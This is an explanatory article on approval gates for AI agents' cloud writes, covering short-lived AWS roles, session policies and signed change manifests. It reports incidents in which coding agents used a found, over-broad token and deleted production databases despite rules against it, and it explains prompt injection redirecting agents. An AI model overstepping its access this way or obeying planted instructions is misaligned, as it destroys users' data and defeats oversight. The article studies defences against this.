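# Approval gates for AI agents' cloud changes: short-lived roles and signed change manifests

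## What is an approval gate, and why put one before an agent's cloud writes?

An approval gate is a check that holds back a change to a cloud account until someone or something other than the requester has authorised it. A cloud account contains the servers, databases, file stores and networks that a customer rents from a provider. The customer controls them by sending requests to the provider's API, the interface through which programs give the provider commands. Engineers used to type these requests or write them into scripts. Many now leave part of the work to an AI agent, a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model receives a task, picks a command, reads the result and picks the next, until the task is finished or the loop stops. An approval gate lets the agent view what is in the account without approval, but holds any request to create, change or delete something.

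Suppose a company asks an agent to lower its Amazon Web Services (AWS) bill. The agent lists the company's servers, reads two weeks of processor measurements, finds one server that has done almost nothing, and proposes to terminate it with a one-line command. AWS would stop charging for the server as soon as it began to shut down, but according to AWS's *Terminate Amazon EC2 instances*, nobody can recover a terminated server. Termination also deletes any attached disk set to be deleted with the server, along with all data on its temporary local disks. An engineer could instead stop the server and start it again later, or turn on termination protection, which makes AWS refuse the command. Whether termination is right depends on facts that processor measurements do not show. The server may be a standby in case another fails, or it may run the payroll on the last day of the month.

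### Reads, writes and credentials

Until the proposal, the agent in this example has only made read requests. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* sorts every action into one of five levels: listing what exists, reading contents, changing tags (the labels that customers attach to resources), writing, and managing permissions. A cloud write is any request that changes something, so it includes changing tags or permissions as well as creating or deleting resources. Administrators can make access depend on tags, and a permission change affects what later requests may do. A mistaken read can leak data, but it doesn't change the account. AWS puts both uploading one file and deleting a whole file store at the write level, so its levels don't rank writes by harm.

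Before carrying out a request, the provider has to establish who sent it. An identity is a person or program that the account recognises. It proves who it is with a credential, a secret such as a password, access key or token, and in most cases anyone who holds the secret can act as that identity. Policies list the actions an identity may take, on which resources and under which conditions. A role is an identity with permissions but no permanent holder. In role assumption, a trusted person or program uses its own identity to get temporary credentials that carry the role's permissions and then expire. Standing access, by contrast, is permission that an identity holds all the time, even when no task needs it.

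Some gates also use digests and digital signatures. A digest is a short fingerprint of data, computed by a hash function. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into a 256-bit digest. If one character of a server's identifier changes, the new digest looks nothing like the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest. A digital signature ties data to a signer, who holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to sign the data (normally its digest), and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check fails if the data has changed since it was signed. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this data, but not that they read it.

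### What a valid credential leaves open

A credential can restrict an agent only on the basis of what the provider checks. AWS's *How IAM works* explains that each request reaches AWS's permission service with the identity that sent it, the action, the resource, data about the resource such as its tags, and circumstances such as the network address and the time. The service refuses requests by default and grants one only if the applicable policies allow it and none forbids it. None of this information covers the reason for the request. For the quiet server, AWS checks whether this identity may terminate this machine, without considering the payroll.

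A permitted request can therefore rest on a bad decision. The agent may have reasoned badly from good data, taking low processor use as proof that nobody needs the server. Its data may be out of date because a colleague moved a service onto the machine after the agent took its measurements. Or someone may have planted an instruction in text the agent read, such as a log entry or support ticket that says to terminate a particular server. This attack is called prompt injection. A language model receives its task and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow the planted instruction as if it came from its user. In all these cases the provider receives the same request that a sound decision would have produced.

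### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental companies, mostly car hire firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depend on, in nine seconds. The database was hosted on the cloud platform Railway. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, on the social network X the next day.

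The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. By Crane's account, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a customer's data. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier. The volume held the production database, and Railway's API carried out the request without requiring confirmation.

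PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses under which its services appear, but the token could do far more. Crane wrote that customers could not limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, so each was "effectively root", able to do anything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab disagreed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gave Railway's side. Abdelwahab wrote that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but that this token had the widest scope, the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Apart from a login scheme for third-party apps, the scopes Abdelwahab listed limit where a token works but not what it can do there. Restricting the token to staging would therefore have prevented this deletion, but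 restricting it to production, where PocketOS presumably needed to manage its domains, might not have.

The two sides also disagree about the backups. Crane reported that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted with it, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy. On Saturday, while drivers were arriving to collect their cars, Crane helped his customers piece together bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. A recent copy had evidently survived, because Railway restored the data and Crane confirmed it. Crane wrote his post, which drew millions of readers, before the recovery, so its account of lost reservations describes the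 situation on Saturday.

Press reports got parts of the story wrong. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, an ABC News article, wrongly calls Cursor Railway's product. The article also includes a statement from Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Leib dates Crane's confirmation to Sunday. Farrant (2026), in the Euronews article *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, dates it to Monday and reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

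Written rules against such behaviour were already in place. Cursor's standing instructions to the model forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would stay within staging. A model's later explanation is poor evidence of what caused its action, but the rules clearly failed either way. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

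The most important missing check was at Railway's end, between accepting a valid token and carrying out an irreversible deletion. If the API had looked up the volume, identified it as PocketOS's production database and waited for a person to approve the deletion, that person could have seen that the agent had confused staging with production, whichever token it had found. Railway's dashboard already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. The API did not, because deployment scripts had always relied on it to run an operation as soon as an authenticated caller requested it.

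Railway closed that gap within a week. Since then, customers have had 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion made through the API, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Unlike a gate, this remedy applies after the write has happened, and it works only for writes that the provider can reverse. It would do little for a write that makes a private file store public, since strangers may copy the files before anyone undoes it.

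Three months later, another agent mistook a production database for a disposable one, this time using access its user had deliberately granted. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), Claude Opus 5 was repairing a personal project's database on 28 July 2026 when it ran a command from the toolkit Prisma and gave the production address as the address of the "shadow database", a scratch copy. Prisma therefore dropped all 22 tables, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that the tool empties the shadow database on every run without asking for confirmation. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the agent's own commands needed no manual confirmation either.

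### From two-person rules to a five-step gate

The remedy is much older than cloud computing. Under the principle of separation of duties, no one person holds enough power to misuse a system alone. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a paycheck that one person prepares and another authorises. Banks split payments the same way, with one clerk entering a transfer and a second releasing it. A two-person rule enforces the split at the moment of action. In the launch centres of American Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

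An approval gate gives the agent the role of the person who prepares the paycheck. The principle requires that neither party can act as the other, which is harder to arrange with agents. A payroll clerk normally can't sign as the manager, but an agent on a developer's laptop may be able to use any credentials the developer has saved there, as the PocketOS agent did.

Designs differ in their parts but follow the same five steps, here applied to the quiet server:

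1. Propose. The agent submits the change it seeks, the termination of one named server, and has no power yet to carry it out.
2. Decide. An approver accepts or rejects the proposal. The approver can be a person, a group or an automated service.
3. Issue authority. After an acceptance, the system creates a permission that did not exist before and limits it in time, in scope or in both.
4. Execute. The agent, or a separate component called the executor, uses that authority to send the request to AWS.
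5. Record. The system logs the proposal, the decision, the request and its result, so that people can later establish who approved what and whether it happened.

A confirmation box in a chat window may control only the decision, not the agent's access. If the agent already holds a credential that can terminate servers, it can still terminate one after the approver refuses. The refusal is only an instruction, and instructions did not stop the PocketOS agent. With an approval gate, no usable authority exists until the approver accepts the proposal.

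That authority takes two main forms. In the first, after the approval, a broker (the service that issues temporary credentials) lets the agent assume a role for a few minutes. Standard advice for cloud customers already tends to favor this approach. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* puts agents with shared, long-lived keys and broad permissions at the lowest of five maturity levels. Short-lived credentials from role assumption appear at the third level, and the fourth adds temporary extra permissions for high-privilege operations, which are withdrawn automatically. In the second form, the approver signs a change manifest, a structured record of one proposed change with its action, target, parameters, conditions and expiry. An executor outside the agent's control then checks the signature and performs only that change.

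If an agent gets a five-minute role with power over twenty servers in order to terminate the quiet one, it could terminate the wrong server, or several, before the role expires. A manifest for one server gives no authority over the other nineteen, but someone has to build and protect the executor that enforces it. A company can also combine the two, so that the executor obtains a short-lived role only after verifying a manifest.

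## How does a short-lived role assumption limit what an agent can change?

On AWS, a program assumes a role by calling `AssumeRole` in the Security Token Service (STS), which issues temporary credentials. The call specifies the role and can also set a duration, an extra policy and some labels for the audit log. If AWS accepts the call, it returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token, which the program uses to sign its requests until the session expires. How much this restrains an AI agent depends on who makes the call and what it specifies.

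### Who may assume a role

A role's trust policy lists who may assume it, and its permissions policy lists what it may do. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, an administrator can admit a caller from the same account either by naming that caller in the trust policy or by trusting the whole account and attaching a separate policy to the caller that permits the call. In an approval gate, trusting the whole account means that anyone who can edit the agent's policies can allow it to assume the role. If the trust policy names only the broker, the agent can't assume the role unless someone edits that trust policy.

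A trust policy can distinguish callers only if they have different identities, so an agent that runs under its developer's identity can assume every role the developer can. AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

The trust policy can also require a six-digit code from a multi-factor authentication device, so that a stolen key alone is not enough to assume the role. A person who supplies this code for an agent takes part in the role assumption, but the code is not tied to any particular server or command.

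When an agent assumes a role, it temporarily gives up its original permissions for those of the role, according to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*. An agent whose own policies allow only reading can therefore still delete resources if it can assume a role that allows deletion. To know what an agent can change, an administrator has to check every role it can assume, directly or through another role.

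The caller can also pass the new credentials to someone else, so a broker can fetch them for an agent that has no right to assume the role. A leaked credential is dangerous for the same reason.

### How a session policy narrows the role

A session policy is an extra restriction attached to one role assumption. AWS grants the session only what both policies allow:

session's permissions = role's permissions policy ∩ session policy

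In AWS's example, a role can list, read, upload and delete files in a file store called `productionapp`. The caller passes a session policy that allows only listing, reading and uploading, so the session cannot delete files. A session policy also cannot grant permissions that the role lacks. A company can therefore use the role to set the maximum permissions in advance and have the broker narrow them for each approved change.

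The session policy is optional, and the caller writes it. A caller that leaves it out gets everything the role allows. If the trust policy lets an agent call `AssumeRole` directly, an agent that has followed a planted instruction can omit the session policy. The policy therefore restrains an agent only if something else makes the call.

Session policies cannot exceed 2,048 characters in total, and AWS applies a second size limit after compressing them. The full identifier of one server takes about 65 characters, so a session policy can list about thirty servers. To cover more, the broker has to identify them another way, such as by a shared tag. If it uses a tag, anyone who can change the servers' tags can change which servers the policy covers.

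File stores, message queues and a few other kinds of resource can carry their own access policies, and the session policy does not always limit the access they grant. If a file store's policy grants access to the role, the session policy still limits that grant. But AWS notes that if the file store's policy names the session itself, the grant is added to the session's permissions and the session policy does not limit it. A session's full name includes a label that the caller picks when assuming the role, so a broker that reuses the same label for every session could pick up a grant that nobody considered during the approval. An explicit prohibition overrides any grant, so a session policy that explicitly forbids an action closes this gap for that action.

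### How the audit log connects a write to its approval

AWS records requests in an audit log, CloudTrail. If the log shows only that the writer role terminated a server, an investigator cannot tell which approval allowed it. `AssumeRole` accepts several labels that can identify the approval.

The caller must name each session, and the name becomes part of the identity shown in the log. The caller can also attach up to 50 session tags, which are pairs such as `ticket` and `CHG-2041`. Policies can test these tags, as AWS explains, so an administrator could allow deletions only in sessions with a ticket tag. The caller needs a separate permission to attach tags, and the administrator can restrict which tags and values it may use.

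The source identity is better suited to identifying an approval. Nobody can change it during the session, and it carries over if the session assumes another role. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* states that every request the session makes includes the source identity. It can hold 2 to 64 characters, and a SHA-256 digest in hexadecimal has exactly 64, so a broker could use the digest of the approved proposal as the source identity. Anyone with the proposal could then recompute the digest and find the matching log entries.

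AWS does not check whether the source identity is true, so an agent that can choose its own could enter a colleague's name or an old ticket number. Administrators can limit the accepted values in the trust policy, but the log is only as reliable as the component that fills in the field. CloudTrail also sometimes omits the source identity when an AWS service acts on a user's behalf.

### How a session ends

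An `AssumeRole` session lasts one hour by default. The caller can request any duration from 15 minutes to the role's maximum, which the administrator sets between one and twelve hours. A program that uses one assumed role to assume another can get at most one hour. That cap will apply to many brokers, because software on AWS usually runs under a role.

AWS offers no five-minute session, but a broker can get nearly the same effect by adding a time condition to the session policy. AWS checks the `aws:CurrentTime` condition on every request, so a policy that allows an action only before 14:05 stops allowing it then, even if the credentials don't expire until 14:15.

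Stopping a session early is harder. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke credentials once AWS has issued them, but that AWS evaluates their permissions at each use. An administrator can therefore make them useless by changing the role's policies. The AWS console has a button for this. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button attaches a policy to the role that denies everything to sessions started before a set time, about 30 seconds in the future so that the policy has time to spread. This cuts off every person and program using the role, including those that did nothing wrong.

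An administrator can stop one session by denying its source identity, as AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes. This works best if the broker gives every approval its own source identity. But policy updates can take a few minutes to take effect, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Revocation can limit a long data theft or a slow series of mistakes, but it will rarely stop an agent in the middle of a destructive command.

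### Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure

Google Cloud and Azure have similar controls but arrange them differently. On Google Cloud, a program can impersonate a service account, an identity meant for software, and receive an access token that normally lasts up to an hour. Google's closest counterpart to a session policy, the Credential Access Boundary, covers only its file storage. To limit access to a server, a broker would instead grant a role with a condition that specifies the server and an end time. Google's Privileged Access Manager can require approval before such a grant. On Azure, Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management lets a person activate a role for a limited period, and an administrator can require approval. Software identities can't activate roles this way, so a broker has to give an agent's identity a temporary role assignment. Azure has no session policy to narrow that assignment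 afterwards, so the broker has to make it narrow from the start, and can limit it to a single server.

### Terminating one server through a broker

In the quiet-server example, the company could set this up with two roles. The agent runs under a role that can list servers and read their measurements. A second role, the writer, can terminate any of the company's twenty servers, and its trust policy names only the broker. The agent proposes to terminate one server, and an approver accepts at 14:00. The broker then calls `AssumeRole` for the writer role, asks for 900 seconds and passes this session policy:

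```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:TerminateInstances",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:eu-west-1:111122223333:instance/i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-05T14:05:00Z"}
    }
  }]
}
```

The session can terminate this server until 14:05. If the holder of the credentials tries to terminate one of the other nineteen, AWS denies the request because the session policy does not include that server. AWS also denies requests to delete a database, because neither policy allows that. Sending the approved command again does no further harm, because the server is already gone.

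Without the session policy, the same 900-second session would let the agent terminate all twenty servers. At ten requests a second, it could send 9,000 requests before the session expired, and even a 90-second session would allow 900. AWS might slow the requests down, but that would hardly help, because terminating twenty servers takes at most twenty requests, and a single request can include several servers. Only the session's scope limits how much damage an agent can do, so a twelve-hour session that can terminate one server is safer in this respect than a 15-minute session that can terminate twenty.

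A short session still reduces the value of a credential that leaks into a log, and it leaves less time for the facts behind the approval to change. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, part of its guidance for agents, recommends combining session policies for each task with sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. It also recommends a permissions boundary on every agent role, which limits the role's permissions even if someone later loosens its own policies.

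AWS policies do not limit how many times a session can repeat an action, so a session that is allowed to launch a server can launch many, up to the account's quotas. Policies also cannot restrict every parameter of every command. For example, a policy may let a session change the settings of one database but be unable to restrict the change to the value the approver saw.

### When a role assumption counts as an approval

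A role assumption that the agent can trigger unaided is not an approval, however short and narrow the session is. If the broker grants every request for the one-server session, the agent effectively has standing access to that server. It can renew its credentials every 15 minutes without anyone deciding whether the server should be changed.

Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) describes such a broker, which it calls a credential gateway. In its demonstration, a user named Alice asks an agent to summarise documents. The agent sends the gateway a signed token showing that it acts for Alice. A policy engine compares the departments Alice may see with those the agent may handle, and finds that both include engineering and finance. The gateway calls `AssumeRole` with a session policy for those two departments' folders and gives the agent a credential that lasts 15 minutes. Another user, Carol, has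 access only to human resources, which the agent may not handle, so the gateway refuses the request before contacting AWS.

This limits an agent to what its user could do anyway, and AWS checks the limit on every request. Red Hat points out that a bug in the gateway cannot grant more than the session policy allows. But the gateway also writes that policy, so a bug there could make the policy too broad, leaving only the role's permissions to limit the agent. Red Hat demonstrated this arrangement for reading. If a company used it for deletions, the gateway would check whether Alice and the agent may delete files in a folder, but nobody would check whether a particular file should be deleted. To turn the gateway into an approval gate, the company would have to add a decision about the particular change before the call to `AssumeRole`.

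Companies already use such a step for their engineers. Just-in-time access gives a person extra permissions on request, for a limited period. AWS's *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center* presents a tool for this called TEAM. An engineer picks an account, a set of permissions, a start time and a duration, and gives a reason. Someone else approves or rejects the request, and the tool prevents people from approving their own. When the period ends, TEAM removes the link between the engineer and the permissions.

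TEAM has weaknesses that would matter more with an agent. An approval covers a set of permissions for a period, so the approver accepts every action those permissions allow. TEAM takes a ticket number but does not check that the ticket exists. A session that starts just before the approved period ends can outlast it. AWS suggests keeping sessions short, for example one hour, to reduce the overlap. An engineer will usually do the job described in the request and log out, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may use whatever else the permissions allow.

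For outside vendors, AWS (2025) introduced temporary delegation, which comes closer to the order of steps that a gate for agents needs. A vendor that wants to install its product in a customer's account sends a request listing the permissions it wants, and it can obtain temporary credentials only after the customer reviews and approves the request. Accepting a request requires its own permission, `iam:AcceptDelegationRequest`, according to AWS's *Review Temporary delegation requests*. The same separation would let an agent ask for access without being able to grant it.

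AWS warns that any role created through a temporary delegation request persists after the vendor's access expires, and the vendor can keep using it. Similarly, if an agent's 15-minute session allows it to create roles or access keys, the agent can give itself access that never expires. A broker should therefore leave permission management out of ordinary writer roles.

### Giving the credential to the agent or to an executor

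After an approval, the broker can hand the temporary credential to the agent, as Red Hat's gateway does. The agent can then use its normal command-line tools, read the error messages and correct its commands, which helps with multi-step work. But the credential is then on the agent's machine, and perhaps in the text that the model reads. A planted instruction could make the agent send it to an attacker, who could use it from elsewhere until it expires. AWS recommends conditions on the source network to make a stolen credential less useful. Even if the credential does not leak, the agent can repeat the approved command or change any parameter that the session policy does not fix.

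Alternatively, the broker can give the credential only to an executor. The agent submits its proposal and later receives the result. It has no write credential to leak, and it can make only the requests the executor supports. The executor can also enforce limits that AWS policies cannot express, such as an exact parameter value or a single use. To do so, it needs a precise description of what the approver accepted, which a signed manifest can supply.

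The risk then moves to the broker and the executor. Together they can obtain every writer session that the company's roles permit, so an attacker who took them over would gain access to far more than one server. Even without a takeover, an executor that pastes the agent's text into a command line lets the agent add a second command to the first. An executor is safer if it accepts a few fixed fields, such as an action and a server identifier, checks each one, and builds the request itself. Someone then has to write and maintain this code for every kind of change the agent may propose, and an agent that meets an unexpected error has to submit a new proposal.

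The executor is the better choice for a single irreversible command, such as a termination, because the agent gains almost nothing from holding the credential. There is a stronger case for giving the agent the credential when the approved work is a repair with many small steps, all on one resource that the company can restore.

### The Distributed Trust Framework

*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026), by two researchers at OpenKedge.io, is the most detailed published attempt to generate such sessions from approvals. It proposes that agents state the change they want instead of calling the provider's API. The system checks each proposal against current facts and company policy. If it accepts the proposal, it writes an "execution contract" that fixes the action, the resource and the time allowed, and enforces the contract through a short-lived identity.

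A month later, in May, *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) added the Distributed Trust Framework, which spreads the decision over several evaluators and records its basis. When an agent proposes terminating a server, the framework first checks what depends on the server, whether it receives traffic, who owns it, whether it has a protection tag and whether an incident is under way. It records these facts in a Justification Proof, which is a structured file, not a mathematical proof, and also contains the proposed change, the policies that apply, a risk rating and a boundary.

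The boundary is the most that an approval can authorise. He and Yu write it as B = (μ, ρ, τ, Ω), where μ is the permitted action, ρ the resource, τ the time window and Ω any obligations, meaning conditions that must still hold at execution. For the termination, μ is the terminate action, ρ is the one server, τ is five minutes, and Ω requires that the server has no active traffic. After an approval, the broker translates B into a session policy and calls `AssumeRole`. Before it releases the session for use, it checks that

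Scope(session) ⪯ B

which means that the session is no broader than the boundary in action, resource, time or obligations. The broker may narrow the session further but may not widen it. Just before the termination, it checks the traffic again. The session policies in the tests had a median of three statements granting permissions and never exceeded 1.8 kilobytes, so they fit within AWS's limit of 2,048 characters.

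Seven evaluators decide whether to approve a change. Two check company policy, two check the state of dependent systems, one rates the risk, one simulates the effects, and one passes cases to a person. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two of these five types, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three. For protected resources, the dependency checkers and the human channel can each veto the change. In general, the framework rejects a proposal if any evaluator with a veto rejects it or if rejections reach a set number. Otherwise, it approves the proposal if enough evaluators agree and escalates it if they don't, for example because too many abstained.

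However, all seven evaluators read the same record, so a unanimous vote can still be wrong if the facts in it are out of date. He and Yu acknowledge this and warn that evaluators with a shared data source or blind spot offer less protection than the same number of independent ones.

He and Yu tested the framework in a simulated cloud with 10,000 artificial requests, split over 50 runs. The requests covered deletions, configuration changes during partial failures and emergency operations. Of these, 7,600 were acceptable. Of the other 2,400, which were unsafe, 900 lacked information about dependencies, 650 relied on outdated facts, 350 targeted protected resources, 300 departed from the approved boundary after approval, and 200 involved an evaluator that returned malformed output. They ran the same requests against two simpler arrangements. In one, the agent had standing access. In the other,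 the agent also had standing access, but a policy check came before it acted.

| Measure | Framework | Policy check only | Standing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests blocked or escalated | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Departures from the approved boundary refused | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean number of resources open to change per approval | 1 | 450 | 450 |
| Decisions that auditors could reconstruct | 99.9% | 58.7% | 23.0% |

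The clearest benefit is that the session policy reduced the number of resources the agent could change from an average of 450 to one. The policy check could refuse a bad proposal, but once it approved a proposal, the agent could change any of those 450 resources.

The framework took 58.3 milliseconds on average to reach a decision, and 171.3 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases. Of that average, collecting the facts took 18.5 milliseconds, running the evaluators 24.3, counting their votes 3.1, and issuing the session 12.4. These times exclude human review, which He and Yu left out of the comparison because it takes minutes.

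The paper also tests the framework with parts removed. With one evaluator in place of the quorum, 61 of the 200 cases with malformed output would have gone ahead. Without the narrow session, all 300 departures from the boundary became possible, even with the quorum and records still in place. Without the unified record, auditors could reconstruct only 52.1% of decisions. The narrow-session result is the most relevant to role assumption because it shows that a careful decision offers no protection after approval if the credential is broad.

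He and Yu tested their own system on cases they had written, so the 100% figures show that it enforced its rules against the failures they had planned for. They describe the test as a validation of the mechanism and do not claim that it would catch every unsafe change in a real company. They also do not report how many of the 7,600 acceptable requests the framework wrongly refused, except to say that it processed all 2,000 emergency requests. That number matters because a gate could block every unsafe request by refusing nearly everything.

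It is also unclear why the policy check let 336 unsafe requests through. He and Yu attribute these misses to outdated facts or missing information about dependencies, but they also report that the check refused none of the 300 departures from the boundary. If those 300 are among the 2,400 unsafe requests, as the paper's breakdown implies, they should account for most of the 336.

He and Yu give their temporary identities a median lifetime of 300 seconds for destructive actions and 120 seconds for emergencies, but AWS does not issue `AssumeRole` sessions shorter than 900 seconds. The broker must therefore enforce the shorter limits, and the paper does mention expiry checks there. These checks work as long as every request passes through the broker. Credentials that someone copied and used directly with AWS could remain valid for another ten minutes after a 300-second identity had expired,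 or thirteen minutes after a 120-second one. A time condition in the session policy, as in the example above, would make AWS enforce the shorter limit.

He and Yu report storing the records in Amazon QLDB, a database designed to reveal any later tampering. AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* lists QLDB's closing date as 31 July 2025, more than nine months before the paper appeared. The tests may have run before then, but He and Yu do not say so. Anyone building the framework now has to store the records elsewhere and show that the replacement also reveals tampering.

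## How does a signed change manifest tie an approval to one action?

When an approver, or a service acting on the approver's decision, signs a change manifest, the approval is valid only for the exact change approved. This property is called binding. A chat reply of "yes, go ahead" lacks it because the reply does not specify the change. If the agent then sends AWS a different server identifier, the same reply still seems to cover it.

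### What the manifest contains

A manifest for terminating the quiet server could look like this:

```json
{
  "account": "111122223333",
  "region": "eu-west-1",
  "resource": "i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890",
  "action": "ec2:TerminateInstances",
  "precondition": {"state": "running", "behind_load_balancer": false},
  "audience": "production-executor",
  "key_id": "approver-2026-01",
  "nonce": "q7Zk1v0T3mXbH9sLw2RcYA",
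  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T14:05:00Z"
}
```

The precondition lists facts that must still hold when the executor acts. Here the server must be running, and no load balancer (a service that spreads traffic over several servers) may be sending it visitors. The audience is the executor that may act on the manifest, and the key identifier shows which key the signer used. The nonce is a random value that appears in only one manifest. Each field closes a particular gap:

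| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| `account` | The executor may make the change in the wrong account. Customers name their own databases, so staging and production can both have one called `orders`. |
| `region` | The same confusion can arise within one account, because AWS allows the same database name in two regions. |
| `resource` | The approval covers every server in the account and region. |
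| `action` | The agent can use an approval to stop the server to terminate it instead. |
| `precondition` | The executor terminates the server even if a colleague has put it into service since the approval. |
| `audience` | Two executors that keep separate lists of used nonces can each carry out the change. |
| `key_id` | The executor doesn't know which public key to use. If it accepts whatever key arrives with the manifest, anyone can sign. |
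| `nonce` | The executor can't tell a copy of an old approval from a new one. If the approved action launches a server, every copy adds another. |
| `expires_at` | An approval that nobody used stays valid for years. |

The agent can propose the first five fields, but the service that collects the approval should set the other four. Otherwise the agent could set an expiry date years away.

A manifest for a termination needs no further settings, but one for enlarging a database must also include the new size. If a command loads files, the manifest must cover those too.

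### Canonicalisation

The signer and the executor each compute a digest of the manifest, so both must start from identical bytes. The example manifest is in JSON, a text format that allows the same data to be written in many ways. One program may put `region` before `account`, another may add spaces, and a third may write 4.5 as 4.50. Each of these differences changes the digest, even though the meaning stays the same.

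Canonicalisation converts the data into one agreed form before anyone computes a digest. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which has four main rules:

- Remove all spaces and line breaks between elements.
- Sort the field names by character code, including those in nested objects, but leave lists in their original order.
- Write every text and number in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5.
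- Encode the result as UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes.

The manifest then becomes a single line, wrapped here to fit the page:

```
{"account":"111122223333","action":"ec2:TerminateInstances",
"audience":"production-executor","expires_at":"2026-12-05T14:05:00Z",
"key_id":"approver-2026-01","nonce":"q7Zk1v0T3mXbH9sLw2RcYA",
"precondition":{"behind_load_balancer":false,"state":"running"},
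"region":"eu-west-1","resource":"i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890"}
```

RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an internet standard, though several open-source libraries implement it.

If the signer and the executor canonicalise a manifest differently, the executor will usually refuse a change that someone did approve. A manifest that can be read in two ways is more dangerous. Suppose it contains `resource` twice, with a different server each time. One JSON library may keep the first value and another the last, so the approver could see one server while the executor terminates the other. JCS therefore forbids duplicate names. Large numbers cause a similar problem. JCS treats numbers as double-precision values, which cannot represent every whole number above 2^53, so 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992 and produces the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.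 The account number in the example is also text, because some AWS account numbers start with a zero and a JSON number can't.

Some projects write their own canonicaliser. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes an agent-control system that sorts the field names itself, and the paper warns that nobody has shown its rules to work as a standard across programming languages. Such code is adequate while the signer and the executor share it, but a company that rewrites the executor in another language has to test that both still produce the same canonical form.

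### Signing and verifying

Once the approver accepts, the signing service canonicalises the manifest, computes its SHA-256 digest and signs the digest with a private key. *ZeroGate* puts a fixed label in front of the digest before signing. If the same key also signs other kinds of record, the label stops anyone from passing off one of those signatures as an approval.

The executor later receives the manifest, the digest and the signature, possibly from the agent itself. It has to treat all three as untrusted, and works through seven steps:

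1. Check the signature. The executor looks up `key_id` in its own list of public keys and uses that key to check the signature on the digest.
2. Recompute the digest. It canonicalises the manifest it received, computes the digest and compares the result with the signed one.
3. Check the audience and expiry. It compares them with its own configured name and its own clock.
4. Consume the approval. It adds the nonce to a store of used nonces, and stops if the store already contains it.
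5. Re-read the live state. It asks AWS about the server and compares the answer with the precondition.
6. Rebuild the arguments. It builds the request from the fields of the manifest and ignores any command text from the agent.
7. Write once. It sends the request to AWS and records the result.

Step 4 has to look up the nonce and store it in one atomic (indivisible) operation. Otherwise, two copies of the executor that receive the same manifest at the same moment may both find that the nonce is not in the store, and both go on to write. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' requests on a separate machine, rejects repeated user messages with a "set if absent" operation in a shared store, which succeeds for only one caller. The same technique works for approvals. The store can delete a nonce after its manifest expires, because step 3 then rejects the manifest.

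Because the executor consumes the approval before the write, the agent has to ask again if the server rejects the write because the precondition fails, or if the executor crashes after step 4, even though nothing has changed. Writing first would be worse, because an executor that crashed before storing the nonce could make the change a second time after restarting. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for authorising agents' tool calls that uses the same order. Its permit for one exact call counts as used before the tool runs, and stays used if the tool fails.

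Even with single use, the executor cannot tell whether AWS carried out the request if AWS's reply gets lost after step 7. Repeating a termination does no harm, but repeating a launch may leave the company paying for two servers, so the executor should check the account before anyone approves another attempt.

### Changing one character of the target

Suppose the approver approves the termination of `i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890`, and a planted instruction then leads the agent to target a server whose identifier ends in 1 instead of 0. The agent changes that character in the manifest and submits it with the original digest and signature. Step 1 succeeds because the signature still matches the original digest, but in step 2 the edited manifest produces a different digest, so the executor refuses the write.

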